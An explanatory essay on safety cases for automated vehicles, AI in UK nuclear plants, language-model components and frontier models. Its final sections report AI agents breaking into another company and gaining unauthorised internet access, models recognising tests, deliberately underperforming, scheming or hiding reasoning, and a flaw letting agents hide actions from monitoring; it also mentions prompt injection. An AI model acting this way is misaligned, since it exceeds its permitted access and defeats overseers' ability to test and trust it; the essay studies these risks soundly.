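| Tests of the brakes and of a conventional monitor | Carry over if the results don't depend on the detector |
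| Miles driven with the old version | Help the new version only if developers can show that it is no worse |

Developers should compare the two versions sign by sign, because an update can introduce new failures even when the total falls. On 2,000 signs, the old version might miss ten and the new one eight. If the old version found six of those eight signs, the update has fixed eight failures and introduced six. All six might be small signs in bright sun, where the developers weren't trying to change the system's performance.

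An impact analysis can follow only recorded dependencies. For example, engineers may have set the decision component to ignore any sign that appears in fewer than three consecutive frames, to filter out the old detector's false detections. If the new detector reports distant signs more intermittently, the car will brake later, even though nobody has changed the decision component. Running the car's complete software on recorded drives is a fairly cheap way to find such effects.

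### Safety cases that update automatically

A company that changes its software every month would struggle to recheck a large safety case by hand. One proposal is to store the case in a machine-readable form that links each claim to its indicators and to specific versions of the evidence. When the model changes, a program can mark the old test results as out of date, rerun the tests and flag any claim whose evidence is no longer sufficient.

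Paterson and colleagues cite Denney and Pai, who studied uncrewed aircraft that use neural networks to taxi by themselves. They derived indicators to monitor during operation and defined corresponding recovery mechanisms, as a step towards a practical "dynamic safety case". A program is also well suited to the bookkeeping. It can reliably flag a test report that describes version 12 when the cars run version 13, a mismatch that a tired reviewer may miss.

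The main objection to automation is that it can hide a broken inference. A program can check that a result exists and exceeds its threshold, but this doesn't show that the result still supports the claim. Suppose the company sends its cars to a city where stop signs often hang from overhead wires. Every night the program tests the detector on the same verification images, gets a recall of 97 per cent and marks the claim green. That result no longer supports a claim about the streets where the cars drive, but no number in the program has changed. The green display may make matters worse if it leads reviewers to stop reading the argument.

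Automatic confidence updates have a similar weakness when the detector supplies its own data. The subjective-logic formula gives a belief of 0.998 for 10,000 signs found and 20 known misses. If the detector also missed 200 signs that nobody noticed, the share it found is 0.978. More driving of the same kind would reduce the calculated uncertainty without correcting the error.

A sensible compromise would be to let the program withdraw support for a claim automatically but require a person to restore it. The developers could also attach conditions to the inferences. For example, the claim that the images represent the operating domain could lose its support whenever the cars enter a new city, until somebody has compared the images with that city's streets.

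### Legal duties for automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. The rules centre on a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The management system must cover the driverless system's full life cycle and undergo audits, and manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026). The draft also required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass/fail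 tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

WP.29 drafted the rules as two documents, a UN regulation and a global technical regulation. The technical regulation takes effect through each country's own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), so a manufacturer's duty depends on where it sells its vehicles.

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but is still working out the details. In June 2026 the government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out draft safety principles, which aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must consider the principles when they authorise a vehicle and use them to assess the performance of self-driving vehicles every year, according to the large-print version of *Automated vehicles*. Neither requirement itself obliges a manufacturer to hold a safety case, although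 it would probably need a similar argument to get its vehicle authorised. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the full regime in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, the BUILD America 250 bill would require safety cases for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles. The manufacturer would have to argue, with evidence, that its vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Despite that title, only a House committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026.

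Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that the duty would not cover most robotaxis and that manufacturers would certify their own compliance. This is a weaker check than in Britain, where an offshore operator can't start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Sidley also asks how American regulators would judge whether a manufacturer's case is good enough.

The bill never reached a vote of the full House, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, published less than two weeks before the current highway law was due to expire on 11 December 2026. Congress was expected to extend that law and leave negotiations to the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, has said he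 won't start from scratch. Campaigners want him to abandon the bill, partly because they believe it would allow a rapid rollout of untested automated vehicles, and a safety case that the manufacturer certifies itself would do little to reassure them.

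## Adding AI to an existing nuclear safety case

Vehicle makers are only beginning to face legal duties to write safety cases, but British nuclear operators have written them for about sixty years. An operator who wants to add AI to a plant must therefore show that it doesn't weaken the existing safety case. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety functions. Most of what is known about the problem comes from trial safety cases that regulators and companies have worked through together for systems still in planning or research.

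### What ONR expects

ONR expects a licence holder to show that its risks are ALARP, and lets it count every relevant risk over the plant's whole lifetime. This can favour using AI. For example, a waste-sorting robot might add a small risk today but let the operator empty an ageing silo years earlier.

A new technology may also increase uncertainty for a while. ONR suggests extra protection during commissioning and early operation, which the operator can relax as experience grows. The operator should decide in advance how much experience is enough. By the failure-free rule, fifty decisions without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 6 per cent.

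The licence holder remains legally accountable even when a contractor supplies the AI, so it needs people who can judge the product and understand how it fails. ONR finds that such skills are limited in the nuclear sector. Suppliers may also treat their training data as intellectual property, which could leave a licence holder accountable for a component whose evidence it can't inspect.

ONR's inspectors judge safety cases against its Safety Assessment Principles. In ONR's *The impact of AI/ML on nuclear regulation* (2021), Adelard found that the principles were strong, but that inspectors would have to interpret the lower-level guidance before they could apply it meaningfully to AI.

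### The two-part test for computer-based systems

ONR expects two kinds of support for a computer-based safety system. **Production excellence** means showing that the developers worked to a high standard at every step, from the first specification to the commissioned system. **Independent confidence-building measures** involve people outside the development team thoroughly assessing whether the finished system is fit for purpose. Together they form a two-legged argument like the one for Sizewell B.

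Adelard explains why AI weakens both legs. Developers usually demonstrate production excellence by complying with accepted standards, which are valuable mainly because each stage of development catches errors from the stage before. A trained network has no readable design for reviewers to check in this way, and good practice in AI changes so quickly that a standard may soon be out of date. Even full compliance would therefore give less assurance than it does for ordinary software.

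The independent assessors can do little with the trained network except test it. If they take their test images from the developers' data set, a gap in that data weakens both legs of the safety case.

Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. The safety case therefore has to be mainly about the system around it.

### Plant inspection in the 2023 sandbox

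In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies discuss how a new technology could meet the rules, without the regulator approving anything. ONR/Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the nuclear industry's first sandbox, which ran in 2023 and covered two uses of AI.

Adelard wrote mock safety cases for the discussions. The top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. The claims below it were that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that meeting them is enough to make the system acceptable, that the system meets them initially, and that it will continue to do so.

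One application used AI on plant data to support claims about structural integrity, meaning that parts such as pressure vessels won't crack or leak. The AI evidence would support the claim that inspections find defects before a part fails. Human inspectors, helped by modelling, have about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a defect. The AI could act as an adviser that recommends places to inspect, or as a supervisor that can cancel an inspection on its own. A wrong cancellation can leave a crack undiscovered, while a wrong recommendation may only waste an inspector's time.

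The participants questioned several parts of this argument:

- **Margins.** Engineers usually deal with uncertainty by making cautious estimates. The group doubted that anyone could define how cautious an AI estimate is. If the AI predicts that a crack will grow by 2 millimetres a year, nobody knows whether doubling the figure is enough.
- **Old data.** When operators move a model to a new phase of operation, they should assume that its training data are no longer adequate unless they can show otherwise.
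- **Faulty equipment.** It would be hard to train the AI to recognise a failed camera or light, so conventional devices should do this.
- **Overruling the AI.** The group wanted users to start with "a spirit of distrust", but recognised that an operator might eventually have to justify ignoring the AI.

ONR's view depended on how much the plant relies on the part. For parts of low safety significance, operators could use machine learning to try out ideas. For the most significant parts, ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as the primary argument, although operators might use it to find out how conservative the existing margins are.

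### Robot arms in a sealed box

The other application was a robotic glovebox. A glovebox is a sealed container in which technicians handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. Robot arms would replace the technicians' hands. In one mode, a person operates the arms remotely, and the AI makes the controls resist movements that would cause a collision. In the other, the AI does the work while a person supervises from a distance. Evidence about the AI would support a claim that the arms avoid dangerous movements, especially any that could breach the box.

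The group didn't think anyone could yet put a failure rate on the AI component. ONR and the Environment Agency advise setting the component's probability of failure to 1 where a failure could have serious consequences.

This assumption is demanding because it counts every movement as dangerous. If the arms make 100,000 movements a year and a conventional force limiter fails to stop 1 dangerous movement in a million, the calculated rate of full-force strikes on the wall is about one every ten years.

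The group's main engineering proposal is to avoid this problem by replacing the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force the arms could exert in a fault. The safety case then needs to show that the container's walls are strong enough, which engineers know how to do.

A licence holder who assumes that the AI always fails can't also claim that it protects technicians from radiation, so the ALARP argument still needs evidence that the AI does the job well.

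### A trial safety case for the glovebox

Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) developed part of a safety case for such a glovebox in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*. They started with a real, modified glovebox with two robot arms for low-activity samples, and imagined adding AI that would use cameras to find a sample, then cut, clean and package it.

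The worst outcome for people was direct exposure to radiation after a complete failure of the system, and the others were cuts and indirect exposure. The AI could contribute to these outcomes by misclassifying an object, interacting with its surroundings in unintended ways or failing to detect that the system was in an unsafe state.

The team used SACE to analyse the AI's decisions and rated the severity of the outcomes to focus on those that might harm people. They then wrote requirements to prevent the dangerous outcomes.

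| Hazardous scenario | Possible result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The arm carries an object towards its own mounting frame and doesn't stop | Damage to the frame and a breach of the glovebox | The arm keeps a safe separation from the frame while travelling |
| The arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached | Spread of contamination inside the glovebox, or damage to the object | The arm ensures that the correct tool is attached when grasping |

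Mulvana and colleagues note that the requirement about the frame could lead to requirements for the vision system, which would need an AMLAS argument. With invented distances, the argument might continue like this:

- **Claim:** The arm keeps a safe separation from the frame while travelling.
  - **Claim:** The controller keeps the arm and its load at least 5 centimetres from the frame, if it has the load's size to within 2 centimetres.
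    - **Evidence:** tests of the conventional controller.
  - **Claim:** The vision system measures the size of every load to within 2 centimetres. *(Undeveloped; needs an AMLAS argument.)*

AI plays only a small part in this argument. If the frame is fixed, the controller doesn't need a camera to locate it. The requirement about tools may not need AI either, because a simple sensor could identify each tool. Mulvana and colleagues found that predefined automatic behaviour could easily replace autonomous decisions in a significant number of cases. This may be their most useful result, because the safety case needs no AI evidence for the decisions replaced this way.

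SACE gave no guidance on how to check that the team had considered every relevant environmental condition, so the team relied on peer review. They analysed only four tasks because the full set would have taken too long, and they left out the hazardous job of passing items out of the glovebox because they judged it beyond current technology. The project was about 40 per cent complete and had not yet produced verification evidence, so it didn't show whether an AMLAS argument would satisfy a nuclear regulator.

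Mulvana and colleagues also conclude that engineers can't apply SACE after they have built a system or chosen its hardware, because the analysis is supposed to shape the design. But they note that very few autonomous systems, particularly nuclear ones, are designed from scratch, and their own project had hardware constraints from the start. An operator adding AI to an old plant will have even less freedom. A sensible compromise would be to treat the existing equipment as fixed at first and change it if the analysis finds a hazard that the AI can't be trusted to avoid.

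The safety case also fits poorly with nuclear regulation, which mostly covers sites and facilities rather than small systems. Mulvana and colleagues found some incompatibilities with the current licence conditions and called for a separate study. The sandbox participants had found that AI that continues to learn during operation could conflict with the conditions on plant modifications and operating instructions, so they recommended locking the algorithm.

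### Reading weld radiographs

ONR led another sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026 with three other regulators and four nuclear companies. It covered two uses of computer vision, weld inspection and nuclear waste. Each model was supervised, did a single task and stopped learning before deployment.

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C want to use AI to inspect welds. A radiographer currently examines X-ray-like images for pores, wormholes and places where the metal hasn't fused. In the proposed system, one AI component would scan the images for defects and another would flag those that need action. A radiographer would review every image with a flagged defect but only a sample of the rest.

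The target is the current industry standard, a 90 per cent probability of detecting an actionable defect, shown with 95 per cent confidence. A model could meet it in a modest test by finding all of 29 independent defects. But the target has to apply to both AI components together. If the first finds 90 per cent of actionable defects and the second correctly classifies 90 per cent of those, the system detects only 81 per cent of actionable defects.

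ONR reports that the developers train and test the models without any images of normal welds. This is a serious gap because a model that reported a defect in every image would pass the detection test, yet the radiographer would still have to review every image. Without normal images, nobody can estimate how much work the system would save.

Checking a sample of the cleared images wouldn't catch many individual mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 welds have actionable defects, and the AI clears two of them. A radiographer who checks one cleared image in ten has about an 81 per cent chance of seeing neither. Sampling is better at showing over many months whether the AI is getting worse.

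The ALARP test also requires the licence holder to consider having both the AI and a radiographer examine every image. If each missed 10 per cent of defects independently, only 1 per cent would escape both. Their misses would probably overlap, because faint defects are hard for both to detect, but two readers should still miss fewer than one. This option would give up much of the estimated £20 million saving on a typical new power station. To reject it, the licence holder would need to show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

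### Measuring sludge and sorting waste

The waste applications came from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites. In one, a camera films drops of radioactive sludge. The AI traces the outline of each drop as it changes shape, and software uses this to estimate how runny the sludge is. An operator then decides how far to fill a storage container. Sellafield has published an estimate that this could save £100 million to £500 million.

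The preliminary target is for the AI to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. Read literally, this allows no exceptions, but a model that characterises 90 per cent of drops correctly, with independent errors, would still fail on about 1 in 36 sets of three. A usable requirement would specify how often a set may fail and how large an error makes a characterisation incorrect. The developers hadn't created the training data yet, so they had time to settle this.

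In the other application, AI identifies particular waste items by sight, a job that people do now. Operators have to separate intermediate-level waste from less radioactive low-level waste, and they currently do this without errors by combining human inspection with radiation checks. The AI detects only about 80 per cent of the items. A conventional gamma detector would then check the radioactivity of the detected items.

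As ONR describes the arrangement, the gamma detector may never check the items that the AI misses, so where those items go matters more than the 80 per cent figure. If every unidentified item goes to the more secure store, a miss costs money but is probably safe, whereas if it goes with the low-level waste, one miss could end the perfect record. Passing all the waste through the gamma detector would give better protection, provided the detector could pick out a radioactive item in a mixed load.

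### How AI fits into existing cases

ONR found no fundamental reason the proposed approaches would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. It stressed that this finding is not a formal regulatory position and rests on limited information. Whether each system can meet its requirements depends on the detailed design, and a separate team of regulators would make any future decision.

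ONR claimed more when it announced the results, saying the project had demonstrated that operators could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within the framework. The project didn't demonstrate that anything was safe. It also didn't compare Britain's goal-based regime with a prescriptive one, so it only weakly supports ONR's view that goal-based rules accommodate AI better.

The technical findings are more useful than these general conclusions. An operator first has to decide what part the AI plays in the existing safety case, including who supervises it and which other layers of protection remain if it fails. In some of the applications, other steps in the work partly made up for the AI's errors, so the case relied on it less. The operator should also compare the AI with conventional alternatives over the system's lifetime, but often has little real-world data for this.

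AI can change people's work in ways that weaken protection the existing safety case assumes. ONR expects safety cases to address whether staff will lose skills as they rely more on AI. For example, a radiographer who mostly sees images with obvious defects may get worse at finding faint ones, and so be less likely to catch defects in images the AI has cleared.

Adelard advises operators to begin with what it calls the **AI-modulated system**. This includes the AI component, the equipment and people around it, and earlier activities that shape its behaviour, such as collecting data and choosing suppliers. Adelard avoids the common term "AI-enabled" because it implies that the AI is beneficial before anyone has shown this.

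Engineers start the analysis by setting the system's boundary. They then describe the system from several perspectives, such as its architecture, the tasks people do and its supply chain. They apply guide words to each description to find hazards, and decide which risks to accept and when to repeat the analysis. For the weld system, a description of the architecture would show two AI components in sequence, while a description of people's tasks would be more likely to reveal the radiographer's loss of practice.

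Adelard also recommends trying out assurance methods at lower levels of autonomy first. The sandbox applications fit its scale roughly as follows:

| Level | What the AI does | Closest sandbox application |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Gives operators information without suggesting an action | Sludge measurements, if the operator works out the fill level |
| Advice | Suggests an action that a person must accept | Recommendations on where to inspect a plant |
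| Limited control | Takes simple actions within fixed limits | Clearing weld images that nobody else reviews |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions | A glovebox that processes samples by itself |

The weld system is easy to put in the wrong row because it advises on the images that a radiographer reviews but makes the final decision on most of the cleared images.

The two organisations differ on some practical points. ONR suggests that showing users how uncertain the AI is helps them trust it appropriately. Adelard warns against relying on an AI model's own confidence scores during operation, because there is little evidence that the scores match the probability that the model is right. ONR also says that not every change requires complete revalidation, whereas Adelard expects any change to the training process to require it. The positions on revalidation are compatible if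 operators reserve partial revalidation for changes that don't affect the model or its inputs, such as a new display.

### The pressure for shorter cases

This analysis makes safety cases longer, while the government wants nuclear regulation to become simpler. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which published its final report in November 2025, complained that safety cases have grown too bulky and wanted the industry to use more digital technology, including AI. The government accepted all 47 of its recommendations in March 2026.

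These aims can conflict. Mulvana and colleagues expect an AI safety case to take at least as much effort as the conventional one it accompanies, which roughly doubles the work at first. Templates and experience should reduce the effort later.

Operators can save more work by changing the design. If a container can withstand the greatest force the arms can apply, the safety case needs a strength calculation and some tests. If the container is weaker, the safety case needs evidence about training images, lighting, camera faults and every later version of the model, and a reviewer would have to read all of it.

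## Cases for systems built on general-purpose models

The computer-vision models in ONR's second sandbox each did only one task. A large language model, trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, can do many, such as answering questions, writing software and operating other programs. A factory or hospital that builds a language model into its own system has to show that the system is safe where it is used, while the model's developer has to show that the model is safe across all the uses people may find for it. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other, because a model that can't help anyone build a weapon may still give a fitter bad advice about a machine.

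### A language model as a component

The stamping-press argument left one goal undeveloped, that the press cannot start while a fitter is working inside it. Suppose the factory buys access to a language model and builds a maintenance assistant for its 40 presses. A fitter types a question, software finds the relevant pages in the manuals, and the model writes an answer. If the answer mentions the electricity supply but not the hydraulic pressure, the press may close on the fitter's arm.

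The factory can follow only parts of AMLAS, because it has no access to the model's training data or training process.

| AMLAS stage | What the factory can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Component requirements | Derive them from the hazards as usual | (Nothing is lost here) |
| 2. Model requirements | Set an error limit for a closed task, such as choosing a procedure | Define the correct answer to every question a fitter might ask |
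| 3. Data | Audit its own manuals and test questions | Audit the supplier's training data |
| 4. Training | Log its choice of model, instructions and search settings | Review the supplier's decisions |
| 5. Verification | Test one version on realistic questions | Extend the results to tasks unlike the tests |
| 6. Deployment | Test the installed system and monitor it | Assume that the model will stay the same |

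The missing data also weaken verification, because the factory can't check whether its test questions, or the public manuals they're based on, were in the training data. The factory's unpublished procedures make better test material, as long as the supplier doesn't train on what customers send.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments. They point out that a supplier may change a proprietary model without notice, so the system's owner can't freeze the version it tested. The model's behaviour also depends heavily on its instructions, the documents it retrieves and the tools it can use. The factory therefore has to test the model together with all of these, and even a new layout for the manuals may require a new test.

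For open-ended tasks with no agreed right answer, Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue by comparison with existing practice that nobody certified. If experienced fitters give each other a dangerous tip once in 100 conversations, an assistant that does so equally often is "no worse than baseline". This argument wouldn't satisfy the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) test if a cheap change could make the assistant safer.

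### Limiting the assistant's role

As long as the model writes the instructions, the factory has to claim that they are safe to follow for any fault in any press. An expert who spends five minutes grading each test answer needs 50 hours to grade 600, and has to repeat the work after every update. Even if all 600 are safe, the factory can only claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 answer in 200 is dangerous. If fitters ask 2,000 questions a year, that could still mean nearly ten dangerous answers a year.

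The factory could instead stop showing fitters the model's text. The fitter scans a code on the press, the model returns only the number of an approved procedure, and conventional software displays that procedure if it belongs to the scanned press. Every procedure for a press begins with the same full lock-off of electricity and pressure. The argument then looks like this:

- **Claim:** No output from the model leads a fitter to work inside a press that can still move.
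  - **Claim:** The fitter sees only approved, unaltered procedures for the scanned press.
    - **Evidence:** tests of the display software.
  - **Claim:** Every approved procedure begins with a full lock-off.
    - **Evidence:** an engineer's inspection of the documents.
  - **Claim:** Fitters complete the lock-off before they reach into the press.
    - **Evidence:** tests of a guard lock that opens only when the power is off and the pressure is zero.

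This argument uses no evidence about the language model. The factory still needs some, because a fitter who follows the procedure for the wrong task may leave a guard misaligned. But the factory now only has to show that the model chooses the wrong task at most once in 200 questions, and a program can grade the 600 tests in minutes. The factory can run a sample every night to catch unannounced updates to the model. If an update raised the error rate to 1 in 20, a sample of 60 questions would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one error.

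The limits have to be in the conventional software because the model might not obey if the factory instructed it to quote only approved procedures. Text hidden in a retrieved document can also contain instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Lee and colleagues give this attack as an example of behaviour that emerges only in tests resembling deployment.

This makes the assistant less helpful, because it can no longer guide a fitter through an unfamiliar fault. Fitters who miss that help may use their phones to ask a public chatbot, which the safety case doesn't cover.

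### The first proposals for frontier models

A model's developer can't limit the safety claim to a particular use, because it doesn't know whether the next customer will be a factory, a hospital or someone planning an attack. The problem is most serious for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for these models that address harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths.

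Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described what such a case might contain. Several developers had already published safety frameworks, which are company policies that set capability thresholds and promise extra safeguards for models that cross them. A safety case is about one model, but Buhl and colleagues say it should also justify the framework. For a model below the thresholds, the developer would have to show that it is below them and explain why that makes it safe enough.

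A developer can argue that the model isn't capable of causing catastrophic harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model wouldn't use its capabilities that way. In one example of the first approach, known as an **inability argument**, experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities, and evaluations show that the model stays below them. The developer adds a margin to allow for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for additional training that uses over 10 per cent of the original training compute. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

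The example sets the limit for unacceptable risk at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the failure-free rule, direct evidence that a system meets this limit would take 30 million years to collect. Practically all the support therefore has to come from the inference that a model that stayed below the red lines can't cause a disaster, which rests on the judgment of the experts who chose the lines. Buhl and colleagues present the example only as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

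Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws while testing the company's defences, including one in a widely used data-compression tool. A developer could hardly argue that such models are incapable of a serious cyberattack, so it has to show that its safeguards work or that the model behaves safely, and both are harder to demonstrate than inability.

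### What tests of a model can support

A capability evaluation gives the model tasks that resemble steps towards some harm. Success shows that the model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different testers, instructions or tools. To argue that the model can't do the tasks, the developer therefore also needs evidence that the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would, for instance by training the model on similar tasks first.

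In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour or get around the safeguards. Each success is direct evidence of a weakness. If a skilled team works for a month and finds nothing, that supports a claim that attackers with similar skill and time would also fail. It doesn't yield a failure rate, because the attacks aren't a random sample.

Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, could reveal a harmful tendency that the model's answers don't show, but its results are partial. Finding the internal pattern that accompanies one kind of deception supports a claim about that kind only, and a model that shows no known pattern may still have one that researchers haven't identified. Lee and colleagues think the mechanisms of large networks can't be interpreted in causal terms, so for now this evidence is better used to check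 behavioural tests than to replace them.

Tests may also fail to cover important risks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the evaluations before deployment had missed. The model's persistence had given it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI suspended access while it built new evaluations and safeguards.

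### When the model recognises the test

Longer and more varied tests can fill gaps like that one, but they may not help if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Unlike a stop-sign detector, a language model may be able to do this, because its training data includes a lot of text about AI testing and artificial tasks are often recognizable.

If a model behaves well in 300 tests, its developers can normally claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misbehaves on fewer than 1 task in 100. But if it recognised 270 of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of its tendencies, only the other 30 provide evidence, and the claim weakens to fewer than about 1 in 10. Even that assumes these 30 tests are typical of real use. In Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for the weight of evidence, a pass on a recognised test has zero weight, because a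 model with bad tendencies would pass it as reliably as a good one. Adding more such tests therefore doesn't strengthen the claim. A model that recognises a capability evaluation can also spoil it by deliberately doing badly.

Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as an implicit argument that a training method can cut the risk of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A scheming model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The drop is good evidence of lower risk only if the model didn't also get better at recognising the tests.

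Developers can look for signs of recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some advanced internal models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. The report is unconfirmed, but a reviewer should expect a safety case to address it.

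### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance at York, think that the frontier safety cases use the name of the method but omit much of its substance. Most of these cases are made after training and amount to the argument that the model is safe to release because the developer tested it and found no serious problem. In their view, no other safety-critical industry would accept that. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety.

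They also find the hazard analysis weak. For example, training can reward something other than what the developers intended. If analysts count only catastrophes, it is unclear whether this is a hazard from the start or only once the expected damage reaches some threshold in the billions. Analysts avoid this problem if they start with the possible harm and work back through its causes, as in SACE.

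Their own example, drawn in GSN, covers two hazardous events: the model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it only appears to share its developers' aims. Each event has claims below it about development, deployment and the period afterwards. For weapons, they point out that developers can't remove every relevant document from the training data. Developers therefore train the model to refuse, and add further safeguards, and someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk does so in writing.

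The criticism of timing is convincing, since a developer who finds a dangerous tendency after months of training has few good options left. The example is less convincing, because it takes its evidence from published research instead of from a single model. A real case would also have to defend the assumption that its list of hazards is complete, which was doubtful even for a stamping press. Feakins and colleagues also suggest that ALARP helps when the severity of a possible harm seems infinite, but it's hard to see how. If the harm is infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate to reducing its probability, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards.

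### Templates for claims, arguments and evidence

Lee and colleagues try to make these cases easier to write and compare by sorting their parts into types:

- **Claims** can be assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based. For the maintenance assistant, examples might be "the assistant is acceptably safe for fitters", "it displays only approved procedures" and "it cannot start a press".
- **Arguments** can be demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, or normative, which could mean an appeal to a standard or an ethical principle.
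- **Evidence** can be empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, model-based or operational.

The types overlap on purpose, and they are probably most useful for exposing mismatches. If a capability claim ("the model cannot do this") is supported only by comparative evidence ("it does this no more often than the previous model"), a reviewer can see that something is missing. Lee and colleagues also want claims to state their conditions, and templates to specify which changes require an update, which suits models that change every few weeks. Reviewers can't use the templates to determine how much evidence is enough. The worked case study covers a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so it is closer to the maintenance assistant than to a frontier model.

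### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In 2026 the proposals began to affect what developers do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

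The guidelines partly meet the York criticism because they apply while the model is still learning. They cover how it is trained, contained and monitored. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜淑情, describes the review process. Someone from another team looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The Nimrod safety case needed a dissent of this kind. Several senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and a newly discovered problem that could invalidate the case triggers a plan for pausing the affected runs.

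The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. They do ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. But Buhl and colleagues stress that good practices alone don't make a safety case, because the developer still has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The blogger thezvi goes further in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He thinks full compliance would be a great improvement, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

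OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

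By November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and said that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The company relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own behaviour in deployment. A safety case for one stage therefore can't simply be reused for the next. A model's harmless behaviour without internet access is weak evidence about what it will do with access.

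OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine, all concerning subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers:

- Training didn't reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Investigators could detect the reasoning behind it.

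These four claims are specific enough to be wrong, which is an improvement on a general promise of safety, but they are not independent. If a model can hide its reasoning, the last claim is false and the evidence for the two before it is much weaker, since a well-hidden attempt looks the same as no attempt. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be left out of the published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the omissions limit its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

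### Whether safety cases suit frontier models

Some researchers think safety cases are a bad fit. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose objections Feakins and colleagues discuss, argues that writing one harms developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. This resembles Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias. Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional method depends on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known kinds of failure, and that frontier models have none of these. A board could approve a poorly understood model because of a polished safety case, when it would have rejected the model after reading a plain list of open questions.

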